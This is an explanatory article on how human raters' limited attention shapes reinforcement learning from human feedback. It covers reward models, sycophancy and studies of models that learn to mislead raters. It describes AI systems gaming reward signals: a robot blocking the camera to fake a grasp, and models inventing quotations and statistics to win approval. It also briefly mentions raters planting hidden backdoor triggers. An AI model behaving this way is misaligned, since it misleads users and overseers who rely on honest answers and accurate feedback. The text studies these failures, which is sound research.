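# How the limits of human raters constrain learning from human feedback

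## What training on human ratings assumes, and what raters can do

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model first learns from a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues, which gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful or truthful. Nobody knows how to write a formula for helpfulness that a computer could maximise, but most people can say which of two answers is better. RLHF uses many such choices to build a numerical score, then trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

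Raters, the people who choose between answers, are often contract workers with many answers to get through. They have little time, their attention wanders, and some of the answers concern subjects they never studied. If a rater misses an error and picks the worse answer, nothing in the training data marks that choice as a mistake. The model may then learn to write answers that are convincing whether or not they are right, or to tell people what they want to hear. It is still an open question how far better pay, tools or statistics could fix these problems.

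### How choices become a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the method that most later work follows. The paper uses it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games, but the method is much the same for a chatbot.

First, a rater sees a prompt and two answers to it (in 2017, two video clips of one or two seconds) and picks the better one. Then the developers fit a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, so that its scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible. Finally, they optimise the policy, which is the model being trained, viewed as a rule for producing answers. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method is attractive because raters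 never see most of these answers. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with its environment.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A gap of 0 predicts a 50% preference, a gap of 1 about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The Elo system in chess likewise uses the difference between two players' points to predict how often one beats the other. Fitting the reward model applies the formula in reverse, so if raters chose A over B 73 times in 100, the model should score A about one point higher. Only the gaps affect the predictions, so no particular score means "correct". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun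 (2026), points out that adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction.

The formula assumes that raters may waver between answers of nearly equal value but pick the better one more reliably as the real difference grows. Christiano and colleagues did not fully believe this even for their short clips, so they built in a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, however large the gap. This accounts for errors that favour neither side, which largely cancel out over many comparisons anyway. But if raters regularly prefer the more polished of two answers because they cannot see that it is wrong, more data only reinforces the reward model's tendency to score polish highly.

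In an example from *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), raters always recognise that outputs of type A have a value of 1. In 40% of cases they recognise that a type B output has a value of 10, and in the other 60% they overlook that value and rate the output 0. The raters' own valuations of B average 4, yet they prefer A in 60% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit would score A about 0.4 points higher than B.

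What the policy then does with a wrong score depends on how hard training pushes. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and Liu and colleagues derive the policy that is optimal under that penalty. In slightly different notation it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the optimisation pressure, the inverse of the penalty's weight. Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, one of them a point ahead. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy gives the leading answer about 2.7 times as often as the other, and at $\beta = 5$ about 150 times as often. The multiplication is the same whether the point reflects a better answer or a mistake that raters keep making. When a policy raises its score without getting better at what developers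 wanted the score to measure, researchers speak of reward hacking.

Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so it makes the same assumption about raters.

### What a rater can afford to check

Contractors in the 2017 experiments read a sentence or two about the task, then spent three to five seconds on the average comparison. That may be enough time to judge whether a simulated robot is doing a backflip, but it isn't enough to judge a 500-word answer about medicine or tax law, because a false answer can look as good as a true one until someone checks the facts.

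Herbert Simon, an economist who studied how people and organisations decide, described this kind of predicament in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He argued that people have limited information and power to compute, and that finding out more takes time and effort, so they must also decide when to stop looking. They often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, examine the options one after another and take the first that passes. Simon saw no evidence that, in choices of any complexity, people act like the "economic man" of the textbooks, who knows his options, ranks every outcome and computes the best choice.

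His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller accepts the first that meets this threshold, although a later buyer might have paid $25,000. The threshold, which Simon calls the aspiration level, rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. In a 1956 sequel, he wrote that organisms "satisfice" and do not, in general, "optimize". This view of choice is usually called bounded rationality.

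Settling for good enough can be a sensible policy. Simon tried it on two chess positions and cut about $10^{24}$ possible lines of play to fewer than a hundred. It works in chess because the player has a sound test. A forced mate wins, so the player doesn't need to check whether another move also forces mate. A rater's test is weaker, because an answer can be clear, thorough and confident but still false.

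Casper and colleagues note that raters often earn a fixed sum per item, which rewards cutting corners. Raters paid this way earn more if they judge answers on fluency and length without checking the facts. Suppose a comparison pays $2, reading both answers for fluency and length takes four minutes, and looking up their factual claims takes another twenty. A rater who only reads the answers earns $30 an hour, while one who also checks the claims earns $5 an hour.

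Raters paid by the hour still have to hurry if their tasks are timed. In 2023 Bloomberg obtained training documents from contractors who rated Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, some tasks asked raters to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, with no need for "a rigorous fact check", and workers sometimes had as little as three minutes. One sample task concerned doses of a blood pressure drug. Two years later, Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former raters of Google's products for a Guardian article, which Casilli (2025) reprinted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. One rater at first had 30 minutes per task, later cut to 15, to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. Another had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics,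 of which he said he had "no knowledge".

Ten workers are a small sample, and they were probably unhappy with the work. Google also told the Guardian that the ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models. The workers' accounts are therefore good evidence about working conditions but weak evidence about what any particular reward model learned.

Studies of what raters attend to fit Simon's picture reasonably well. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) relates overall quality scores to ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, while factual errors and inconsistencies lowered it much less. Raters who miss errors would produce this pattern, but so would raters who notice them and do not much mind. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) compares 50 written justifications from subject experts with 50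 from crowdworkers. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20, as one would expect if knowing a subject makes checking easier. Ease of understanding, which takes no effort to notice, was the most decisive consideration for both groups.

Length is an especially misleading shortcut for judging quality. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that as answers grow longer, models add more speculative details and a larger share of the statements is wrong. A rater who mistakes length for thoroughness will sometimes reward this speculation and error. However, some judges in the question-answering study preferred short answers even when they were incomplete.

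### Which limits better practice could remove

Casper and colleagues divide the problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which developers could address by doing RLHF better, and fundamental ones, which can be overcome only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better practice may still ease a fundamental problem, but developers have to avoid it by other means or make up for it with other safeguards. Five of the problems they list are most directly about what raters can do.

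| Limit | Label | Reason that Casper and colleagues give |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mistakes from limited time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality checks can address them |
| Partial observability: the rater does not see everything relevant | Tractable | Developers can show raters all the information the policy has |
| Inability to judge hard tasks | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited, and models may surpass it |
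| Raters can be misled | Fundamental | Human fallibility remains, and training pushes the policy to exploit it |
| Cost against quality of feedback | Fundamental | Good and varied examples take more effort, and budgets are finite |

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a clear example of partial observability from the early experiments. A robot was supposed to grasp an object while raters watched through a camera. It learned instead to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the raters. The robot did not need to intend to deceive them, because training favoured whatever movements they approved of. The developers solved the problem in this case by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

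This kind of fix is harder with text. Casper and colleagues add that a rater who lacks time, attention or care effectively lacks information too, even when everything is on the screen. Printing the sources under an answer serves the same purpose as the white lines, but it does little for a rater who has only three minutes.

Hard tasks and misleading answers are separate problems that are easily confused. A rater who lacks the mathematics to follow a proof can't judge it, even if nothing about the proof is persuasive. Misleading answers bias the rater's errors toward approval. Because the reward model measures approval, training pushes the model toward any manner of answering that wins approval it doesn't deserve. A confident tone can do this, as can sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering a person at the expense of truth or sound judgement.

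Casper and colleagues call the line between their labels "soft". They offer the entry on simple mistakes as a marginal case, because nobody can eliminate such mistakes but the remedies are clear. The entry on cost makes the line even less clear. Better working conditions largely mean more paid time per answer, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the time per comparison gets half as many comparisons. Developers could therefore address a problem labeled "tractable", but the label is a poor guide to whether they will do so under commercial pressure.

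The other label is also imprecise, because it depends on what still counts as RLHF. Research on scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems well when human time and ability are limited, includes giving raters an AI assistant that points out flaws. This approach keeps the comparisons, reward model and optimisation, but the raters no longer judge unaided.

### Problems that better raters would leave in place

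Even raters with unlimited time, complete knowledge and perfect attention would disagree about values, such as how blunt an answer should be, and a single reward model would tend to side with the majority. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% among raters, or between raters and researchers, in three well-known projects. The disagreement comes from both differing values and carelessness, and the rate alone doesn't show how much comes from each. High agreement also doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate. One worker Bansal interviewed described meetings to reconcile conflicting ratings in which the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers".

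Even a highly competent rater could be malicious. A rater who prefers harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears could plant a hidden trigger in the model. Casper and colleagues think better rater selection and quality checks can address this problem, and say it is unclear how feasible such attacks are.

Even flawless labels from well-meaning raters would not guarantee a good reward model. Many scoring rules fit the same comparisons, and the one the reward model learns may rely on an incidental feature that stops correlating with quality once the policy produces unfamiliar answers. Giving raters more time per answer does not solve this problem.

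### The place of human ratings today

Developers now use cheaper signals alongside human ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares responses in place of human raters, sometimes using a written list of principles. Liu and colleagues report that this can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue at a much lower cost. But AI judges have their own biases, and many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

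For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human ratings with a program that checks the answer or runs the code and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Programs can't verify tone, safety or most of what people mean by helpfulness, so Liu and colleagues regard these checks as a complement to RLHF rather than a replacement.

The human workforce is still large, though its exact size is uncertain. The Nation (2025) gives one organiser's estimate that Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 contract workers for its AI. In September 2025, according to a Slashdot summary, WIRED reported that Google had laid off 200 such contractors. Internal documents suggested that the contracting firm GlobalLogic was using raters' work to train a system to rate answers automatically. A system trained that way learns from the same human judgements, including their oversights.

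## What theory says limited attention does to the training signal

In the example from Casper and colleagues, raters miss the value of the better answer, B, 60% of the time, so the reward model ranks A first. Each choice records which answer looked better but not by how much, so six wins for A by 1 point outweigh four wins for B by 9 points. Casper and colleagues conclude that comparisons lead to policies with high median rather than high average performance. If raters noticed B's value slightly more than half the time, the ranking would be correct, so a modest change in attention can change which answer training favours.

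### A model of the inattentive rater

The example simply assumes that raters overlook things. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, starts from the cost of looking. The paper builds on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of more information against the effort of taking it in. Simon's house seller stops at the first acceptable offer. A rationally inattentive rater is more calculating, and spends exactly as much attention on a comparison as it is worth to them. Even this rater makes mistakes, because checking everything costs too much. The chance of preferring A to B then follows

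$$\log \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = d + a\,(V_A - V_B)$$

The left side is the log-odds that a rater picks A, which is 0 when raters split evenly and 1 when about 73% pick A. $V_A$ and $V_B$ are deliberative rewards, the values a rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier $a$ is 1 divided by the price of information, so doubling the price halves the effect of a difference in deliberative reward on the log-odds. The default $d$ is anything that tilts the choice regardless of the evidence, such as a habit of picking the first answer or a preference for bullet points. With $d = 0$ and $a = 1$, the equation is the Bradley-Terry model.

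The theory yields this formula only for a fixed state of the evidence. Xing adopts it as a general description of raters, "motivated by rather than derived from" the theory, and treats the effects of order and layout as part of the default. The results that follow are theorems about raters who fit the formula, and whether real raters fit it is an empirical question.

Suppose 52.5% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which is a log-odds of 0.1. The answers may differ in value by only 0.1, with raters giving them full attention ($a = 1$). They may also differ by 10, with $a = 0.01$, if both are fluent but B gives a dangerous dose of a drug and almost nobody looks it up. Xing calls the first case "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". A Bradley-Terry fit gives both pairs a gap of 0.1, which is right for the first but 100 times too small for the second, so the model gets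 almost no training signal favoring the safe dose.

Explaining Casper and colleagues' example with Xing's formula requires the default as well as low attention. B is worth 9 more than A, yet the log-odds are 0.4 in A's favour. Low attention can shrink that difference but can't reverse it, so something else must push raters towards A. A plausible explanation is that A's merits are visible at a glance, and raters who can't see what is good about B judge by what they can see.

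### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even without defaults, and even when most raters choose correctly in every pair. Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be nearly identical except for an obvious mistake in C, while A is organised so differently that it is hard to compare with either. The table shows one set of numbers that fits the example, with each pair compared equally often.

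| Pair | True difference | Attention $a$ | Observed log-odds | Raters choosing the better answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% | −0.07 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.27 |
| B over C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.33 |

The gaps between Bradley-Terry scores have to add up. If A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, then A must lead C by 0.6, but the raters' choices put A only 0.1 ahead of C. No scores can match all three results, so the best fit spreads the discrepancy of 0.5 equally over the three pairs. Each fitted gap is then about 0.17 away from the observed one, which is enough to put B ahead of A. With C at 0, A scores about 0.27 and B about 0.33. Xing finds the same wrong order with larger gaps, when the majorities are about 60%, 60% and 88%.

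The ranking also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. By Xing's approximation, A would return to the top if the developer collected more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, even with the same answers and raters.

### Why the choices alone cannot settle it

Xing proves that, without further assumptions, a developer cannot estimate uneven attention from raters' choices and correct for it. For example, if 60% of raters prefer A to B, the log-odds are 0.4. A may be better by 0.4, with raters fully attentive, or better by 4, with $a = 0.1$. The raters may have noticed nothing and picked A out of habit, so that $a = 0$ and $d = 0.4$. A may even be worse by 1, with a default of 1.4 in its favour. All four explanations predict the same 60%, so asking more raters would not distinguish them.

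The same freedom exists across a whole dataset, because whatever values and levels of attention a developer assumes, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly. If there are no defaults, the developer can tell from the majority in each pair which answer is better, but not by how much.

Even when raters' choices fit a single set of scores perfectly, those scores may not measure quality. If raters consistently prefer concise answers, that preference can fit into the scores without contradiction, and the reward model learns it as though it were quality.

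Xing suggests recording how long raters take, which could provide information that their choices don't. The evidence is an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits per trial), while their response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average over ties and 1.4 seconds over the largest differences. It isn't clear that this would carry over to chatbot answers, because a rater who never suspects a false claim has no reason to hesitate, whereas anyone who looks at the bars can see the difference.

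### What low attention costs in labels

Even in the easiest case, low attention is expensive. Suppose the developer knows $a$, knows that there is no default, and knows that two answers differ by $\delta$, but not which is better. Xing shows that any method with an error rate of at most $\alpha$ needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{2(1-2\alpha)^2}{a\delta \tanh(a\delta/2)}$$

labels. For an error rate of 5%, that is about 4 labels when $a\delta = 1$ and about 324 when $a\delta = 0.1$. These are lower bounds, and a simple majority vote would need roughly 1,080 labels in the second case. When $a = 0$, no number is enough.

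Where the important differences are hidden, a developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better with fewer, slower judgements. Checking the facts might make a comparison take six times as long, as in the earlier pay example. If it also raised attention tenfold, from $a\delta = 0.1$ to $a\delta = 1$, the minimum would fall from 324 quick comparisons to 4 slow ones, which take as long as 24 quick ones. Nobody knows how much an extra twenty minutes would actually raise attention.

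### From a tilted score to a sycophantic policy

So far the damage is confined to the reward model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what optimisation then does to the policy. They consider prompts in which someone states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let $g$ be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. If training reaches the optimal policy for optimisation pressure $\beta$, the share of agreeing answers changes by

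$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta r}\right]}$$

where $r$ is the learned score, and the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. The factor $e^{\beta r}$ is the weight by which training multiplies an answer's probability. Agreement therefore increases exactly when agreeing answers carry more of this weight on average than corrections do. Under light pressure it is enough to compare the average scores of the two groups.

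Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with a false belief, every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0.5, and $\beta = 2$. Training multiplies the agreeing answers by $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and the corrections by $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The new share of agreement is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 7.39}{0.3 \times 7.39 + 0.7 \times 2.72} \approx 0.54$$

Agreement with the false belief rises from 30% to 54% at $\beta = 2$, and would reach 84% at $\beta = 5$. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training, because this kind of training reweights answers the model already gives. A model that started at 1% agreement would still agree less than 3% of the time at $\beta = 2$.

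Under heavier pressure, the average score can be misleading. Suppose corrections still average 0.5, but one in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0. At $\beta = 2$, those few corrections receive so much weight that agreement drops to well below 1%. A reward model that gives high scores to even a minority of good corrections can therefore prevent sycophancy, at least in this idealised setting.

Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap to the raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, the only comparisons that can create it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices exactly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the raters' average log-odds of preferring the agreeing one. The gap of 0.5 in the example corresponds to raters who prefer the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. This fairly mild preference is enough to raise the policy's rate of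 agreement from 30% to 54%.

Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing such a gap, because a few lopsided losses weigh heavily in an average of log-odds. If nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the rest win only 1% of the time, agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons but get the lower average score. Majority preference also predicts the scores less reliably when no set of scores fits the raters' choices, which uneven attention tends to cause. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which raters favour agreement by 0.32 on average but the fitted scores are slightly lower for agreement.

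Raters may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared mistaken beliefs matter much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Inattention could also produce this preference, since a rater who hasn't checked the facts can still see which answer is more supportive. The theorems are the same in all these cases, so they show how a preference for agreement spreads through training, but not that limited attention causes it.

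To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or an objection. For each prompt they generated 64 answers with instructions to agree and 64 with instructions to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic where correction had.

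This is good evidence for the step from scores to behaviour but weaker evidence about raters. The two sets of instructions may have produced different styles as well as different opinions, and a reward model might simply prefer the more encouraging style. The reward models also had only 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones.

The same mathematics suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

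$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{\beta r}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. In the worked example $\lambda$ is 0.5, which cancels the gap and returns agreement to 30%. The remaining 30% is the starting model's own sycophancy, which the penalty leaves alone. In practice the developer also needs a program that detects agreement with false beliefs, and training may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test their version of the penalty, although they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

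### When the errors wash out

Raters' limited attention can do less harm if it is equally low everywhere and there are no defaults. The learned scores are then the true values multiplied by $a$, so the ranking is correct. Since the optimal policy depends on $\beta$ times the score, a developer can make up for halved attention by doubling the optimisation pressure. But attention is unlikely to be so even. In the experiment with tilted bars, the same difference affected some people's choices six times as strongly as others', even though the task was a simple visual one. Differences between chatbot answers also vary in how easy they are to notice, from an obvious refusal to a subtle error in a proof.

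Mistakes average out over thousands of raters if they are independent and favour neither side. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish two ways this averaging can fail. They are concerned that stressful working conditions may change what raters prefer, but the same arithmetic applies to any influence that raters share.

If a fifth of the labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points too likely to prefer one kind of answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 points. Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift, even if every rater works independently. Moving a preference from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the score gap, which at $\beta = 5$ multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by about 1.8.

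Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it makes a large sample less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these figures for illustration, and nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. Some correlation probably comes from two things Casper and colleagues describe, which are common misconceptions and instructions that set constraints on answers and can lead raters to prefer evasive ones.

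The most promising reply is to model how reliable each judgement is. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate answers' values and raters' reliability together, using known facts about the rater such as age or education. Their method is consistent with Xing's impossibility result because it fixes part of the formula for reliability in advance. Without that assumption, reliability and value could not be separated using the data. The method also has no default term, and it ties reliability to the rater rather than to the pair of answers. It can therefore discount a careless rater, but it can't account for well-hidden errors that a careful rater misses.

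In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to estimate how likely it is that the choice in each comparison reflects a cognitive bias, such as the sunk cost fallacy, and give suspicious choices less weight in the fit. In their main test, simulated raters chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained on these labels without this adjustment answered correctly about 1.8% of the time, compared with 67.6% with the adjustment and 42.4% before any of this training.

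The gain depended almost entirely on whether the AI judge could identify the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model improved by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds where the judge did little better than chance, the improvement was 1 point or less. The method gets around Xing's result because the judge adds information that the raters' choices lack, so it can only help with errors that the judge recognises. It also needs some raters to have chosen correctly. In the simulation a quarter of the labels were right, and the model could learn from them once the others were given less weight. If every rater misses the same error, the model has no correct labels to learn from.

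### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for traces of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbots' answers. If a single score per chatbot explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of chatbots would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. In the earlier example with A, B and C, they add up to 0.5.

After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 chatbots. No set of scores could reproduce 4.2% of the pattern in these votes, a part Xing calls cyclic. In votes simulated from a Bradley-Terry model, noise alone produced a cyclic share of 2.5% on average, and the share reached 4.2% less than 1% of the time ($p = 0.008$). The result is somewhat fragile, since counting ties as half a win for each side weakens it to $p = 0.06$. Even so, a single score per chatbot describes the votes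 well overall.

Xing notes that this does not establish inattention as the cause. The votes come from many people and many kinds of prompt, and pooling them can itself create cycles, for instance if one pair of chatbots was compared mostly on coding questions and another mostly on poetry. Splitting the votes by subject doesn't settle the matter. The excess was largest for coding, where careful checking takes effort, but that result was not statistically significant, and there was no excess for mathematics, where checking might be expected to be just as hard. A better test would vary how much time or information people have when they judge the same answers, and see whether their choices change.

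## What raters miss, in experiments and in deployed systems

An experiment can measure how often people approve of false answers if the researchers choose tasks with known answers. Chatbot Arena votes can't be used for this, because nobody recorded which answers were true. In a widely cited experiment, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) kept raters' time fixed and compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF.

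### Three minutes per question

The reading task used passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words), each with a question and two possible answers. The model picked an answer and wrote an argument for it. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions for each task and paid raters more for correct judgements.

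For reading, the researchers trained with two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and a more general one learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated raters' habits. Raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the official set. This crude rule correlated with raters' verdicts almost as well (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

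| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The raters also made an effort, using the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spending slightly longer on programs written after training than on those written before (558 seconds against 540).

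Even before RLHF, raters were wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The comparison is rough because raters could also answer "not sure", which counted as rejecting the model's answer. Still, such quick judgements contain little information about which answer is true. More time would probably help, although Saunders and colleagues, whose study the next section describes, found that raters miss errors even without a time limit.

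The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but did so more convincingly afterward. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the arguments stuck to one answer and supported it with plausible quotations, some made up and some taken selectively from the passage. In an answer about open-access publishing, the model made up figures for the economic benefits. One rater agreed with the answer because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

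The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied more on their own tests. In one case, the pre-RLHF program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the rater wrote. The post-RLHF program passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the rater's. Training had rewarded programs for passing easy tests, the kind raters tended to write.

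When Wen and colleagues also trained on actual correctness, accuracy improved and false positives rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than optimisation alone, led the model to learn to persuade.

### What the reward models never saw

The main challenge to these results is Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The researchers had planned to build on the experiment, but found problems in its code. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers, but doubt that this experiment shows how much that happens in ordinary RLHF.

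Their main objection is that in the reading task, the raters could see the passage, but the reward models were given only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring. The models could therefore reward an argument for sounding convincing but not for being faithful to the passage, which in Xing's terms means the attention multiplier for truth was zero.

The policy had little more information, because the code cut each passage to about 480 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer the question. A policy that can't work out the right answer can raise its score only by arguing better. When they reran the original training, the resulting policies each settled on one letter, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time.

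They then repaired the setup that used the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Jiaxin Wen, the original paper's first author, replied that these features were deliberate. Wen said that withholding the passage from the reward model imitated raters who have no time to check a long text, and that judges in earlier studies hadn't seen the whole text either. Wen added that training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on them. Chandna and colleagues object that judges in the earlier studies had other help in checking arguments, and that the paper mentions neither the missing passage nor the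 cuts. They are slightly unfair about the missing passage, because an appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them, though few readers would notice its absence.

Wen's defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. Raters with three minutes do skip most of a long passage, and their error rates suggest that they learned little from it. But a policy that has seen a tenth of the passage doesn't represent a commercial chatbot well, because the chatbot can usually read the whole document it is asked about. The chatbot can therefore often raise its score by being right, which this policy mostly could not do.

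The repaired experiment covers only one of the three setups and has no human raters. A model that is right 72% of the time could still defend its remaining mistakes more persuasively than before, and only a human study would show whether it does.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the step-by-step reasoning but removed the full passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text alone therefore can't explain the original result, and the change of model or prompting must also matter. They also defined reward hacking narrowly, requiring the score to rise while accuracy fell. This excludes a policy whose score rises while its accuracy stays at chance, although that policy has also learned to raise its score from the reward model without getting better at the task.

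The flaws in the programming result are less serious. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, so the size of that effect is unknown.

The experiment is good evidence that when a reward measures persuasiveness and hardly measures truth, RLHF can produce wrong answers that fool people who have the evidence in front of them. It is weak evidence about how often commercial training uses such a reward. The dispute does not affect the raters' error rates before RLHF, because those rates describe how well people judged answers the model gave before this training.

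### Raters who know the subject

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested the expectation that specialists give more reliable ratings than hurried generalists. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm, after practising with the scales together for 90 minutes.

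The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores have almost nothing in common, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists disagreed more about answers on suicide and self-harm than about answers on ADHD.

Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards, not because they were careless. When rating whether answers were clear about the limits of AI, one psychiatrist gave 92% of them a 2, and explained that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI earned a high mark. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not present itself as therapy. More time would not settle this disagreement, and averaging their scores produces a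 standard that neither of them holds.

The figures probably overstate the problem for RLHF, though. If one psychiatrist scores every answer a point lower than another does, their measured agreement falls, but they would still prefer the same answer in any comparison. Jafari and colleagues did not collect comparisons. They also chose the three psychiatrists for their different specialties and outlooks, so the study shows that qualified people can disagree this much but not how common such disagreement is.

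### Agreement and paid raters

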